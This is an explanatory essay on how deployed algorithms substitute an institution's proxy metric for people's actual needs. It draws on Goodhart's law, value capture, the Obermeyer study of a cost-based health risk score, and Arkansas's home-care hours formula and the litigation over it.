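# Need-Profile Substitution in Deployed AI Systems: When an Institution's Metric Replaces the Affected Person's Need

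## What it means for a metric to replace a need

Suppose a courier company uses software to choose where each parcel goes, and judges the software by the share of parcels delivered at the first attempt. A parcel left at a pick-up shop counts as delivered. A woman with a broken ankle orders dressings and painkillers, and the software sends them to a shop a mile from her flat, because a delivery to a shop almost never fails. The company's first-attempt rate goes up, but she needed the parcel brought to her that day. Nobody told her that the software was choosing destinations to raise that rate.

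Need-profile substitution is a name for this pattern. A proxy metric, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of something harder to measure, becomes the working goal of an AI system where the affected person's need should have been, and the person does not know. The affected person is anyone whose situation the system's output changes: a patient, customer, job applicant, claimant or user, whether or not she chose the system or paid for it. The vendor is the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it on people. Four conditions have to hold together:

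1. An affected person has a need that someone could identify and write down, along with what would count as meeting it. That written statement is the need profile.
2. The vendor or deployer optimises the system for another quantity, or judges it by one. Cost is an example, and so is the containment rate, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a member of staff.
3. For some people, the action that does best on that quantity is not the one that best meets the need.
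4. Nobody tells those people.

Possible cases of need-profile substitution come from health care, home care, insurance, customer service, public telephone lines, hiring and consumer chat assistants. The term is not established, but researchers have studied parts of the problem under other names. Statisticians and computer scientists ask whether a model's target matches what its owner cares about, and economists study incentives and what happens to a measure when people are under pressure to meet it. Philosophers write about metrics that replace people's values, and lawyers ask what a company must tell its customers.

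### Needs, wants and the means of meeting them

Ordinary speech is a poor guide to what somebody needs. In *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, Watkins and Human (2022) give the example "I need coffee", which makes coffee sound necessary and without alternative. They want AI developers to distinguish needs from passing wants, and they propose a more robust definition of a need as the gap between what someone has achieved and what they want to accomplish. One reason needs and wants get confused is commercial. People often spend their own money on what they desire rather than what they need, and companies can identify desires much more easily.

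A need also differs from the means of meeting it, which philosophers call a satisfier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of recreation, a need that one person meets with music and another can meet only by walking in the mountains. The woman with the ankle needs treatment today, which either home delivery or a neighbour with a car would provide. If a need profile lists "home delivery" as the need, every refused request will look like a substitution, even when she got her dressings another way.

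Some philosophers doubt that needs matter in themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Barry held that if Mary needs a hat, only what she needs it for matters. David Wiggins replied that for some needs, the word "need" already specifies the purpose, which is to avoid harm to the person. A need profile is neutral between these views as long as it includes both the thing needed and its purpose.

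Deciding who gets to write the profile is harder. Bradshaw (1972), in *A taxonomy of social need*, found administrators and researchers using four definitions. Normative need is a shortfall from a standard that experts set. Felt need is what people say they need when asked. Expressed need is felt need turned into a demand for the service. Comparative need is the need of people who go without a service that others with the same characteristics receive. All four can be wrong. Experts disagree with each other and may apply middle-class norms to working-class lives, while people may not know that a service exists or may be reluctant to admit a loss of independence. Waiting lists omit people who need a service but never ask for it, for reasons that Bradshaw says include stigma, distance, charges and off-putting procedures. This omission matters a good deal for AI, because a model trained on records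 of past service use learns mostly about expressed need, and those records don't distinguish people who never asked for help from people who didn't need it.

Authors disagree about who may define a need partly because the definition affects who gets resources. Watkins and Human point out that it can decide whose needs come first and who gets nothing, and that an AI system allowed to determine a patient's needs would have far more power than one that only offered options for care. The usual objection to letting outsiders decide is paternalism. James Griffin imagined scholars who prefer a library extension to exercise equipment, even though they need only the equipment, and it seems odd to force the equipment on them. Several theorists answer this objection fairly well by giving the people in need a part in the decision, but this does not settle what to do when a patient and a doctor still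 disagree. The philosopher Stephen McLeod has even questioned whether people can know their own needs. A claim of substitution is therefore strongest when the expert and the affected person agree about the need but the system works towards something else, because otherwise the dispute may be about the need itself.

### The loss, in symbols and in one example

Write N(a) for how far an action *a* meets the need, and M(a) for the value of the metric after the same action. Outcomes are uncertain, so the system works with expected values, written E. A system tuned to the metric picks the action with the highest E[M(a)]; call it a_M. A system tuned to the need would pick the action with the highest E[N(a)]; call it a_N. The loss from using the metric is

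L = E[N(a_N)] − E[N(a_M)].

L is never negative. It is zero whenever the action that is best for the metric is also best for the need.

A hypothetical clinic has one place on a programme of extra nursing care. Its software predicts each patient's medical costs for the coming year and gives the place to the patient with the highest predicted costs.

| Patient | Predicted cost, in dollars (M) | Days of serious illness the place would prevent (N) |
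|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12,000 | 2 |
| Ben | 5,000 | 10 |

Ana gets the place, which prevents two days of illness instead of the ten it would have prevented for Ben, so L is eight days. Ben's own loss is the full ten. His costs are low because he lives far from the clinic and rarely goes. The software made no mistake about cost, so a more accurate prediction of cost would not change the choice. An algorithm that ranked American patients by cost had the same structure.

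Cost is the target variable, or label, in this example, meaning the quantity the model learns to predict. The problem is construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it stands for. Across a thousand patients, sicker people probably do cost more on average, so predicted cost could look like a decent measure of need overall and still put Ana and Ben in the wrong order.

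Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) applies construct validity, an idea from psychology, to computer systems. Its premise is that many things worth measuring, such as socioeconomic status, are unobservable, so a modeller can only infer them from observable data by making assumptions. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives a hiring example. An employer wants to measure "employee quality", decides that past salary reflects it, and then computes past salary as a three-year average. Both steps are open to dispute. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the gap between a measure and what it stands for "proxy-construct mismatch", and gives the examples of a school that uses graduation to stand for academic success and a hospital that uses readmissions to stand for quality of care.

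The mismatch can be hard to see from the data alone. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how Mullainathan and Obermeyer searched medical records for the best predictors of a future stroke. Accidental injury, a benign breast lump and colonoscopy were among the strongest, which makes no medical sense. The records captured strokes only through billing codes, which appear only when someone has reached a doctor and had the right tests. The model was therefore largely identifying people who use a lot of health care.

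### Goodhart's law

A metric may track a need well until someone makes it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in monetary policy in 1975. Central banks in several countries had tried to control inflation by targeting quantities that had a stable relationship to it, and in most cases, according to Thomas and Uminsky, the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated this as the better-known "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern popularised his version.

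David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises. Regressional Goodhart can occur whenever the metric correlates imperfectly with the goal. A basketball coach who drafts players on height alone will get some who play poorly, and the clinic's choice of Ana over Ben is the same kind of error. In extremal Goodhart, hard optimisation pushes the metric into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, walking more is good for most people until they walk so much that it damages their knees.

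Causal Goodhart arises when the metric and the goal share a cause but the metric does not produce the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. If a scoring model learns to use length as a sign of quality, selecting for high scores produces longer answers that are no better.

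In adversarial Goodhart, people game the metric. When England set targets for emergency waiting times in the 2000s, some hospitals cancelled operations to free staff for the emergency room, kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were, according to research by Bevan and Hood that Thomas and Uminsky cite. Thomas and Uminsky also explain that machine learning is especially prone to Goodhart's law because training adjusts a model to reduce a numerical loss, which makes the measure the target from the start.

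How much damage follows depends on how the error is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as M = G + ξ, the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, very large errors are rare and Goodhart's law is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, enormous errors are common enough to fill the top of the ranking. M and G then correlate negatively among the top scores, so a higher score there goes with a worse result. A metric that correlated well with the need across an ordinary sample may therefore still fail badly for the cases it ranks highest, which are often the ones a system acts on.

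### Value capture

Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure, but not what happens to the people who adopt it, which is the subject of the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024). Nguyen tells of a relative whose European holiday was governed by two friends' step counters. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they called off dinners when they had missed their daily goal. He defines value capture in three parts: an agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; the agent's surroundings offer a simplified and usually numerical expression of them; and that expression, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning. He described the last part as "the simplified version takes over" in a podcast interview around the release of his book *The Score*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

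An organisation can be the agent. Nguyen also describes "application capture", where the stated values stay the same but the metric determines how they are applied day to day. His example is an academic who still claims to care about truth but judges each article by its citations. A hospital that still describes its purpose as patient care but settles every case by predicted cost would also fit this description.

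Value capture and need-profile substitution can occur separately, though. The step-counting friends' own values changed, and they had bought the devices themselves. The woman with the ankle still wants what she wanted before, but the courier company's goal has narrowed, if it was ever wider. Nguyen's definition of value capture also doesn't require concealment, so people can enter into it with full information.

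He leaves out controlled use of a proxy. Someone who counts steps to get healthier still controls her own values if she checks after a few months whether her body feels better and drops the counter if it does not. An institution can use a metric in the same way, provided it has some means of checking whether the need is being met.

### When maximising a proxy does harm

Imperfect proxies are common, and many do good. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when maximising one makes things worse. He starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a list of features describes the state of the world. True utility depends on all of these features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another.

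In this model, if optimisation converges on a state with the best possible proxy score, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could reduce one of those features and use the freed resources to increase a measured one. That would raise the proxy score, so the earlier state could not have been the best one.

A small example from the paper shows how this can reduce utility. True utility is x + y, where neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has both features at about 3.32, for a utility of about 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts only *x* leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of about 4.25. This is a loss if the starting point is (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a small gain if it is (2, 2), where utility is 4.

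Driving the unmeasured features to their floor is therefore not always harmful, so showing harm requires a further condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used compactness. Neth finds this too weak, since the floor may stop the decline before things get worse than they were, and also too strong, since it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every best state keeps at least one unmeasured feature above its floor; maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, holds if some unmeasured feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually does worse than leaving things alone.

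Each condition has its own measure of loss. Ideal proxy loss compares the proxy's result with the best available result, and is the L above. Actual proxy loss compares it with the status quo. The difference matters when a vendor reports its results. If the clinic had no nursing programme before the software arrived, giving the place to Ana prevents two more days of illness than before, so the vendor can truthfully report an improvement even though L is eight days. If a nurse used to pick the patients and would have picked Ben, the actual loss is also eight days.

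This argument has limits when applied to deployed systems. The results describe the long run, Neth says that the model mostly leaves out uncertainty and strategic behaviour, and few deployers push a metric anywhere near its maximum. The argument does establish that optimising a metric creates pressure to neglect whatever the metric omits, wherever the two compete for the same money or time.

A proxy can also be harmless in the model. If the same action maximises both the proxy and true utility, no one loses anything, so there is no need-profile substitution. A proxy can be "locally valid", meaning that raising it from the present position improves things for a while. Someone who stops in time benefits overall, but it is difficult to know when true utility has begun to fall if effects are delayed or have other causes. Finding out what people really need also takes resources, and if these are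 worth more than the ideal proxy loss, it is better to use the proxy.

### Poor prediction, unequal treatment and open rationing

Ben can lose his place in other ways that look much the same to him. Suppose the software's target is days of illness prevented, which is the right one, but it wrongly estimates his figure at one day. Better data would help correct that prediction error. If the target is cost, better data only make the software choose Ana more reliably.

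Or suppose the software estimates both patients correctly, but the clinic then demands a higher score from people in Ben's district. The software has the right target, but the clinic treats patients unequally. Fairness checks are meant to catch this, but *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that they do not directly address whether an algorithm predicts the intended construct. The paper offers a statistical test for that question, based on discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure of one thing be distinguishable from a measure of another. A wrong target can also cause unequal treatment. Researchers have questioned the use of arrest as a stand-in for offending in models that predict reoffending, because arrest may track offending more closely for one race than for another.

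Open rationing is different again. Under scarcity, any rule leaves someone's need unmet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests measuring a claim by the gap between what a person has and what she needs, so a woman who needs 2,000 kilocalories a day and gets 1,500 has a claim to 500 more. When there is too little food to meet all such claims, somebody has to choose a principle for dividing it. Suppose the clinic tells its patients that the single place goes to whoever has the highest predicted cost, because the programme exists to save money. Ben still loses ten days to illness, and the rule may well be unjust, but he knows what it is and can argue against it or look for care elsewhere. If the clinic's leaflet instead promises the place to "the patient in greatest need" while the software ranks by cost, the clinic has not told him the actual rule.

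## Patients ranked by cost instead of illness

The clinic that chose Ana over Ben was imaginary, and so were its figures for illness. In most real cases, an organisation records the number it is optimising but not the need, so an outsider can suspect a substitution but can't measure it. American hospitals are an exception because they hold bills, diagnoses and laboratory results for the same patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used one hospital's records to measure how far a commercial risk score, which ranked patients by expected cost, differed from how ill they were.

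### The programme and the score

The hospital used the score to fill places on a "high-risk care management" programme. These programmes give patients with complicated chronic illness a dedicated team of nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. A patient with diabetes and heart failure needs enough attention to keep both conditions under control, and the programme meets that need if she avoids a flare-up that would have put her in hospital. Places are expensive, so hospitals have to choose who gets them.

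Software scored every patient during the programme's enrolment period. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment. Cases above the 55th percentile went to the patient's primary care doctor, who looked at some background data and considered whether the patient would benefit.

The model behind the score used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medication and detailed costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. There were good reasons to predict spending. The programme existed partly to save money, and it seemed plausible that patients with the highest future costs had the most to gain. Claims data also record spending well, whereas no dataset has a variable called "future health needs", as Obermeyer (2024) later told the US Senate in *AI will transform medicine and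 the health care system*. Predicting cost was also the industry's convention, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million Americans a year.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues studied all the hospital's primary care patients on risk-based contracts between 2013 and 2015. Under these contracts, a hospital bears some of the financial risk of its patients' care. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the results. The researchers had each patient's score, bills and medical record for each year, so they could check whether Black and White patients with the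 same score went on to have the same costs and whether they were equally ill.

Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs in the following year. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The model would therefore have passed a check against its own target, which was cost.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The researchers calculated from earlier trials and long-term studies that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference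 in mortality.

To see what this did to enrolment, they simulated a programme without the gap. They repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients whom the score automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

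### How an accurate prediction becomes a biased one

Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, and their average score was slightly higher. They were also sicker, averaging 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. But among equally ill patients, measured by number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year.

A simplified example shows why that is enough. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a White patient's yearly costs, and a Black patient with the same conditions costs $1,800 less because she receives less care. With four conditions each, he costs $8,000 and she costs $6,200, so a model that predicts cost perfectly will rank him above her. She would need 4.9 conditions to reach his score. In general, if costs are *kH* in one group and *kH − d* in the other, where *H* is the number of conditions, a patient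 in the second group has *d/k* more conditions than a patient in the first group with the same score. As at the imaginary clinic, a more accurate model of cost would not help.

The gap *d* has several probable causes. Even with insurance, poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients have reason to trust the health system less. In one randomised trial that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when they saw a Black doctor. Black patients also had less spending on specialists and planned surgery and more on emergency visits and dialysis, roughly as one would expect of people who get treatment late.

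*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions*, an abstract from earlier in 2019, described the same finding in terms of whose goal the model served. It stated that cost "is being appropriately optimized" from the private perspective, and attributed the problem to the difference between what hospitals and insurers were pursuing and what matters to society, including health. On this account, the billing records measured cost correctly and the model predicted it correctly, so a programmer looking for a bug would not have found one.

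In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call this label choice bias, which is error that arises because the variable a model predicts differs from what matters, and differs more for some groups than for others. Their example of ordinary prediction error is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs. It performs poorly in Black patients, probably because its makers relied mostly on data from White patients.

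Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, offer a formal criterion. Let Y be the true need, Y′ the proxy and A the group a person belongs to. Where the need is a cause of the proxy, as illness is of spending, the proxy is unbiased if

Y′ ⊥ A | Y,

which means that once you know how ill someone is, knowing her race tells you nothing more about her costs. The $1,801 gap is evidence that costs fail this condition. Their analysis also has an awkward consequence for engineers who mean well. A common way to make a model accurate for every group is to fit a separate model to each. With a biased label this can itself introduce unfairness, because each model then learns its own group's level of spending, including the shortfall.

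### Changing the target

If the choice of target caused the problem, changing it should help. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest, again without race as an input. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

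| Target variable | Black patients in the group | Share of everyone's total costs | Share of everyone's avoidable costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The Black share nearly doubles between the first row and the last, while the other columns change much less. All three targets would have looked reasonable to someone checking overall accuracy. The middle row also weakens the financial case for predicting total cost. The researchers cite evidence that care management increases spending on primary care and help at home, and works mainly by preventing emergencies. The model trained on avoidable cost found more avoidable spending than the model trained on total cost, so even a hospital interested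 only in savings had a reason to choose a different label.

The best figure here, 26.7%, is well below the 46.5% in the simulation. The simulation swapped patients using data on illness that had already occurred, which a model scoring them in advance would not have. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

Doctors could have corrected the ranking, since they reviewed everyone above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection within each score band would have produced 18.3%, so the doctors made very little difference. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions within each band would have produced 26.9%. These simulations leave out administrative factors that also affected enrolment, such as which practice a patient attended, but the doctors' review seems to have been a weak safeguard.

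The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together, they kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

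This is an impressive result for such a small change, but some improvement was to be expected, because the new target was partly a measure of health and the ranking was judged against chronic conditions. The experiment showed that the new ranking matched illness more closely, but it did not test whether anyone stayed healthier as a result.

### What the vendor, regulators and insurers did next

Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, sold the product, Impact Pro, to hospitals. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. According to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. The departments called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not", as quoted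 in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That is correct, and the researchers had said much the same in their abstract, but it doesn't answer the complaint, which was about using predicted cost to decide who needed help. Optum added that the study's conclusions were misleading because hospitals were meant to combine the model with other information and, above all, with the doctor's knowledge of the patient (quoted in Morse, *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*). At the hospital in the study, however, patients with the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and the doctors' review barely changed who enrolled.

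The two replies raise a fair question about who made the substitution. Optum built a model of cost, and a hospital treated its output as a measure of need. But Obermeyer told the Senate that many developers of cost predictors claim to predict "health risks" or "health needs". In a scenario in the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, the head of a hospital team calls such a tool a "risk engine" and is confused when a colleague asks which variable it predicts. The colleague finds the answer, next year's costs, in the developer's promotional material. If people inside the hospital may not know what the tool predicts, patients are even less likely to. However, the 2019 study did not examine what anyone had told the patients, so the evidence that they were uninformed is much weaker than the evidence about cost and illness.

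In December 2019 Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden wrote to Medicare's administrator, the Federal Trade Commission and five large insurers to ask what they were doing about biased algorithms (Park 2019, *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*). A University of Chicago initiative started that November helped health systems list and check their algorithms. Its director says in Chicago Booth's *Holding Algorithmic Bias at Bay* that it hardly needed to advertise: "People came to us." By 2021 the *Playbook* team had worked with dozens of organisations, including insurers, and had found label choice bias more often than any other kind.

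Later progress is harder to see. In February 2024 Obermeyer told senators that many of the biased algorithms from the study "remain in use today". At the same hearing, Wyden said the federal health department did not "really oversee" such systems, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026). By then, Medicare's administrators had told the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans to make sure, before adopting an algorithm, that it would not introduce or worsen bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches*. In July 2024 New York's financial regulator went further and told insurers to look for a less biased alternative whenever a test showed a disproportionate effect on some group, according to Newsday. But that guidance covers underwriting and pricing,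 so it would not apply to a hospital choosing patients for extra nursing.

These measures all address bias between groups, which is a narrower problem than a wrong target. Ben lost his place because he lived far from the clinic. A hospital could equalise its scores by race and still pass over rural patients of every race who rarely see a doctor. Obermeyer made this point to the Senate and proposed that public programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers state plainly what the algorithms predict.

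### When more information makes the ranking worse

A hospital that has only cost data can't retrain its model to predict illness. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that the hospital may still improve its ranking of patients by giving the model fewer variables. This goes against the usual advice in machine learning to include every available variable, on the grounds that a useless one will do no harm.

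Their main example comes from criminal justice, where courts want to predict offending but can only observe arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. That person is still more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its prediction of arrest but worsens its prediction of offending.

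In general, let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs a model already has and Z one more input. The simple model predicts Ŷ_X = E[Y′ | X] and the complex one predicts Ŷ_XZ = E[Y′ | X, Z]. The theorem says that if

Cov(Ŷ_XZ, Y | X) ≤ 0,

then the simple model's mean squared error in predicting Y is no greater than the complex model's. To see why, expand the squares. The complex model's error minus the simple model's error is

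(E[Ŷ_XZ²] − E[Ŷ_X²]) + 2(E[Y·Ŷ_X] − E[Y·Ŷ_XZ]).

The first bracket is never negative, because an extra input cannot make the predictions vary less. When the condition holds, the second is not negative either, because among people alike on X, the extra variation does not rise with the true outcome. Where the prediction is linear in Z, leaving Z out is better if, among people alike on X, Z rises with the proxy and falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent noise, more information helps, as is usually advised.

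Past spending may be a poor measure of need in health care. Of two patients with the same recorded conditions, the one who spent more last year will probably spend more next year. She may just live near a good hospital, and the other patient may have had so few tests that her record understates her illness.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future cost, using the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had released to imitate the hospital's records without exposing real patients. One model used all 150 variables, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size they tried. It also selected more Black patients.

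This result may help explain why the actuarial firm Milliman (2020) reported no sign of bias when it tested two of its own risk models for Medicare patients using the 2019 study's definition. Those models were based on diagnoses, and that choice of inputs could have made a real difference, though a vendor's test of its own products deserves some caution.

The rule is hard to apply because it requires knowing how an input relates to the true need, which a deployer who has only cost data can't observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample of people, or checking whether the choice of inputs holds up under a range of plausible assumptions.

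### Whether the sickest patients gain the most

Chronic conditions are a better target than cost, but they are still a proxy. Like the stroke records described earlier, diagnoses miss people who never reach a doctor, as the *Playbook* acknowledges. If poor access leaves more disease undiagnosed among Black patients, the real gap in illness is wider than the recorded one, and a model trained on diagnoses will miss part of it.

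Ben should have had the clinic's place because of the illness it would have prevented, regardless of how many conditions he had. Someone with advanced kidney failure may be very ill but gain little from extra nursing appointments, while someone whose diabetes has recently got out of control may gain a lot. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the idea that the neediest patients benefit most as a "key assumption" that health systems make. They showed that cost differs from need by measuring how ill the overlooked patients were, but they did not estimate how much illness the programme would have spared them, so the loss L in the earlier notation is still unknown.

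Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, tested the assumption on data from five randomised trials. The trials covered capital grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for chronic headaches, and small school classes in Tennessee. With Y(1) as a person's outcome with help and Y(0) as the outcome without it, targeting by risk selects the people with the worst expected Y(0). Targeting by benefit selects those with the largest expected effect,

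τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain. In the job training trial, there was essentially no relationship between risk and benefit. Risk alone left much of the variation in benefit unexplained.

Targeting by benefit clearly beat targeting by risk only in the school trial when the models had to predict benefit from the information available about each person. The other datasets had too few people, or too little information about each person, to show who would gain. Sharma and Wilder then simulated a much better predictor by ranking people on estimates that already contained information about their outcomes. With this ranking, targeting by benefit produced significantly more total welfare in all five trials. It usually still did better when they deliberately biased the data or gave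 extra weight to people at high risk. The simulated result is best read as an upper limit, since no real system can see outcomes in advance and the ranking had a built-in advantage.

None of the five trials tested care management, so they can't settle whether a hospital should rank patients by illness or by expected benefit. They do suggest that illness is a defensible target while good evidence on benefit is missing. Some people would also give the sickest patients priority even if others would gain more, and Sharma and Wilder accept that their analysis, which judges a policy by its outcomes, does not address that view. A hospital that wanted better evidence could award some of its places by lottery among patients near the cut-off and follow both groups for a year. It would help as many people as before and learn how much illness a place on the programme prevents, and for whom.

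## Home-care hours set by a formula

A home-care programme decides how many hours a week somebody will come to help a disabled or older person live at home. Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, needed help to get out of bed, use the toilet and bathe. A nurse visited her and allotted 56 hours of care a week, the most the state's programme allowed. A need profile for Dobbs would list each task she needed help with and how often. It would also include going to yard sales, which she loved, because a person can be clean and fed and still never leave the house.

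A formula turns an assessment into a number of hours in two steps. Rules first sort the person into a category, c = g(x), where x is the set of answers the assessor enters. The programme then looks up the hours or money for that category, h(c). The software may apply the rules wrongly and put the person in the wrong category, or the category may be right but provide too few hours. Even when both steps work as intended, people in the same category can need quite different amounts of help, and nothing outside x can affect the result.

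### Arkansas replaces the nurse's judgement

In 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses set the hours of care in ARChoices, its home-care programme under Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. It adopted Resource Utilization Groups, a system designed by InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers, that groups people by the resources their care uses. According to The Verge's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), the algorithm fills about 20 printed pages and uses some 60 descriptions, symptoms and ailments, such as fever, weight loss and ventilator use, to place people in categories, each with its own number of hours. A short list of rules like this can replace a person's need with something else just as well as a large machine-learning model can.

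Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for people facing reassessment, lists the answers that affected the outcome. One was about "eating", which meant getting food and drink into the mouth, not preparing a meal. A man who can lift a fork but can't stand at a stove would look independent on that item, but he would go hungry if nobody cooked for him.

In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who fought the change, writes that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts. He reports that people with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia and multiple sclerosis faced losing 20% to 50% of their hours, and that some lay in their own waste, developed bed sores or missed medical appointments. De Liban was their advocate, so this is one side's account. The people who later sued in state court alleged an average cut of 43%, which would take someone on the 56-hour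 maximum down to about 32. Cerebral palsy and quadriplegia don't usually improve from one year to the next, so cuts of this size must mean that the nurses had been giving too many hours or that the formula gave too few.

The state argued that the old system was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a spokesperson called the new assessment "much more objective", The Verge reported. Recipients answered that the state lacked evidence of any such bias. Their reply is fair, but the state was right that assessors had wide leeway, which usually produces some inconsistency.

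### What the lawyers found and what the courts ordered

Two of the people who lost care were Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. Their case came before a federal judge, D.P. Marshall Jr., in 2016. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, who invented the algorithms, found that the department's software had put Jacobs in a less severe category than it should have. The mistake was in the first step, sorting people into categories, so Jacobs would have received the wrong hours even if the hours for every category had been generous. She and her family probably could not have found the mistake themselves. The department had some warning, since legislators had questioned it in 2015 about payments to a contractor for similar software that did not work.

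The federal ruling required the department to tell recipients why it was reducing their hours, so that they could challenge the cut. It did not address whether the categories measured need properly.

In January 2017 seven people with disabilities, including Ledgerwood, sued in state court. They argued that the department had hidden the algorithm from public input and so broken the state law on how agencies make rules (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight*, 2017). The circuit court found that they were likely to win and temporarily blocked the new rule. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order on 9 November 2017 in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

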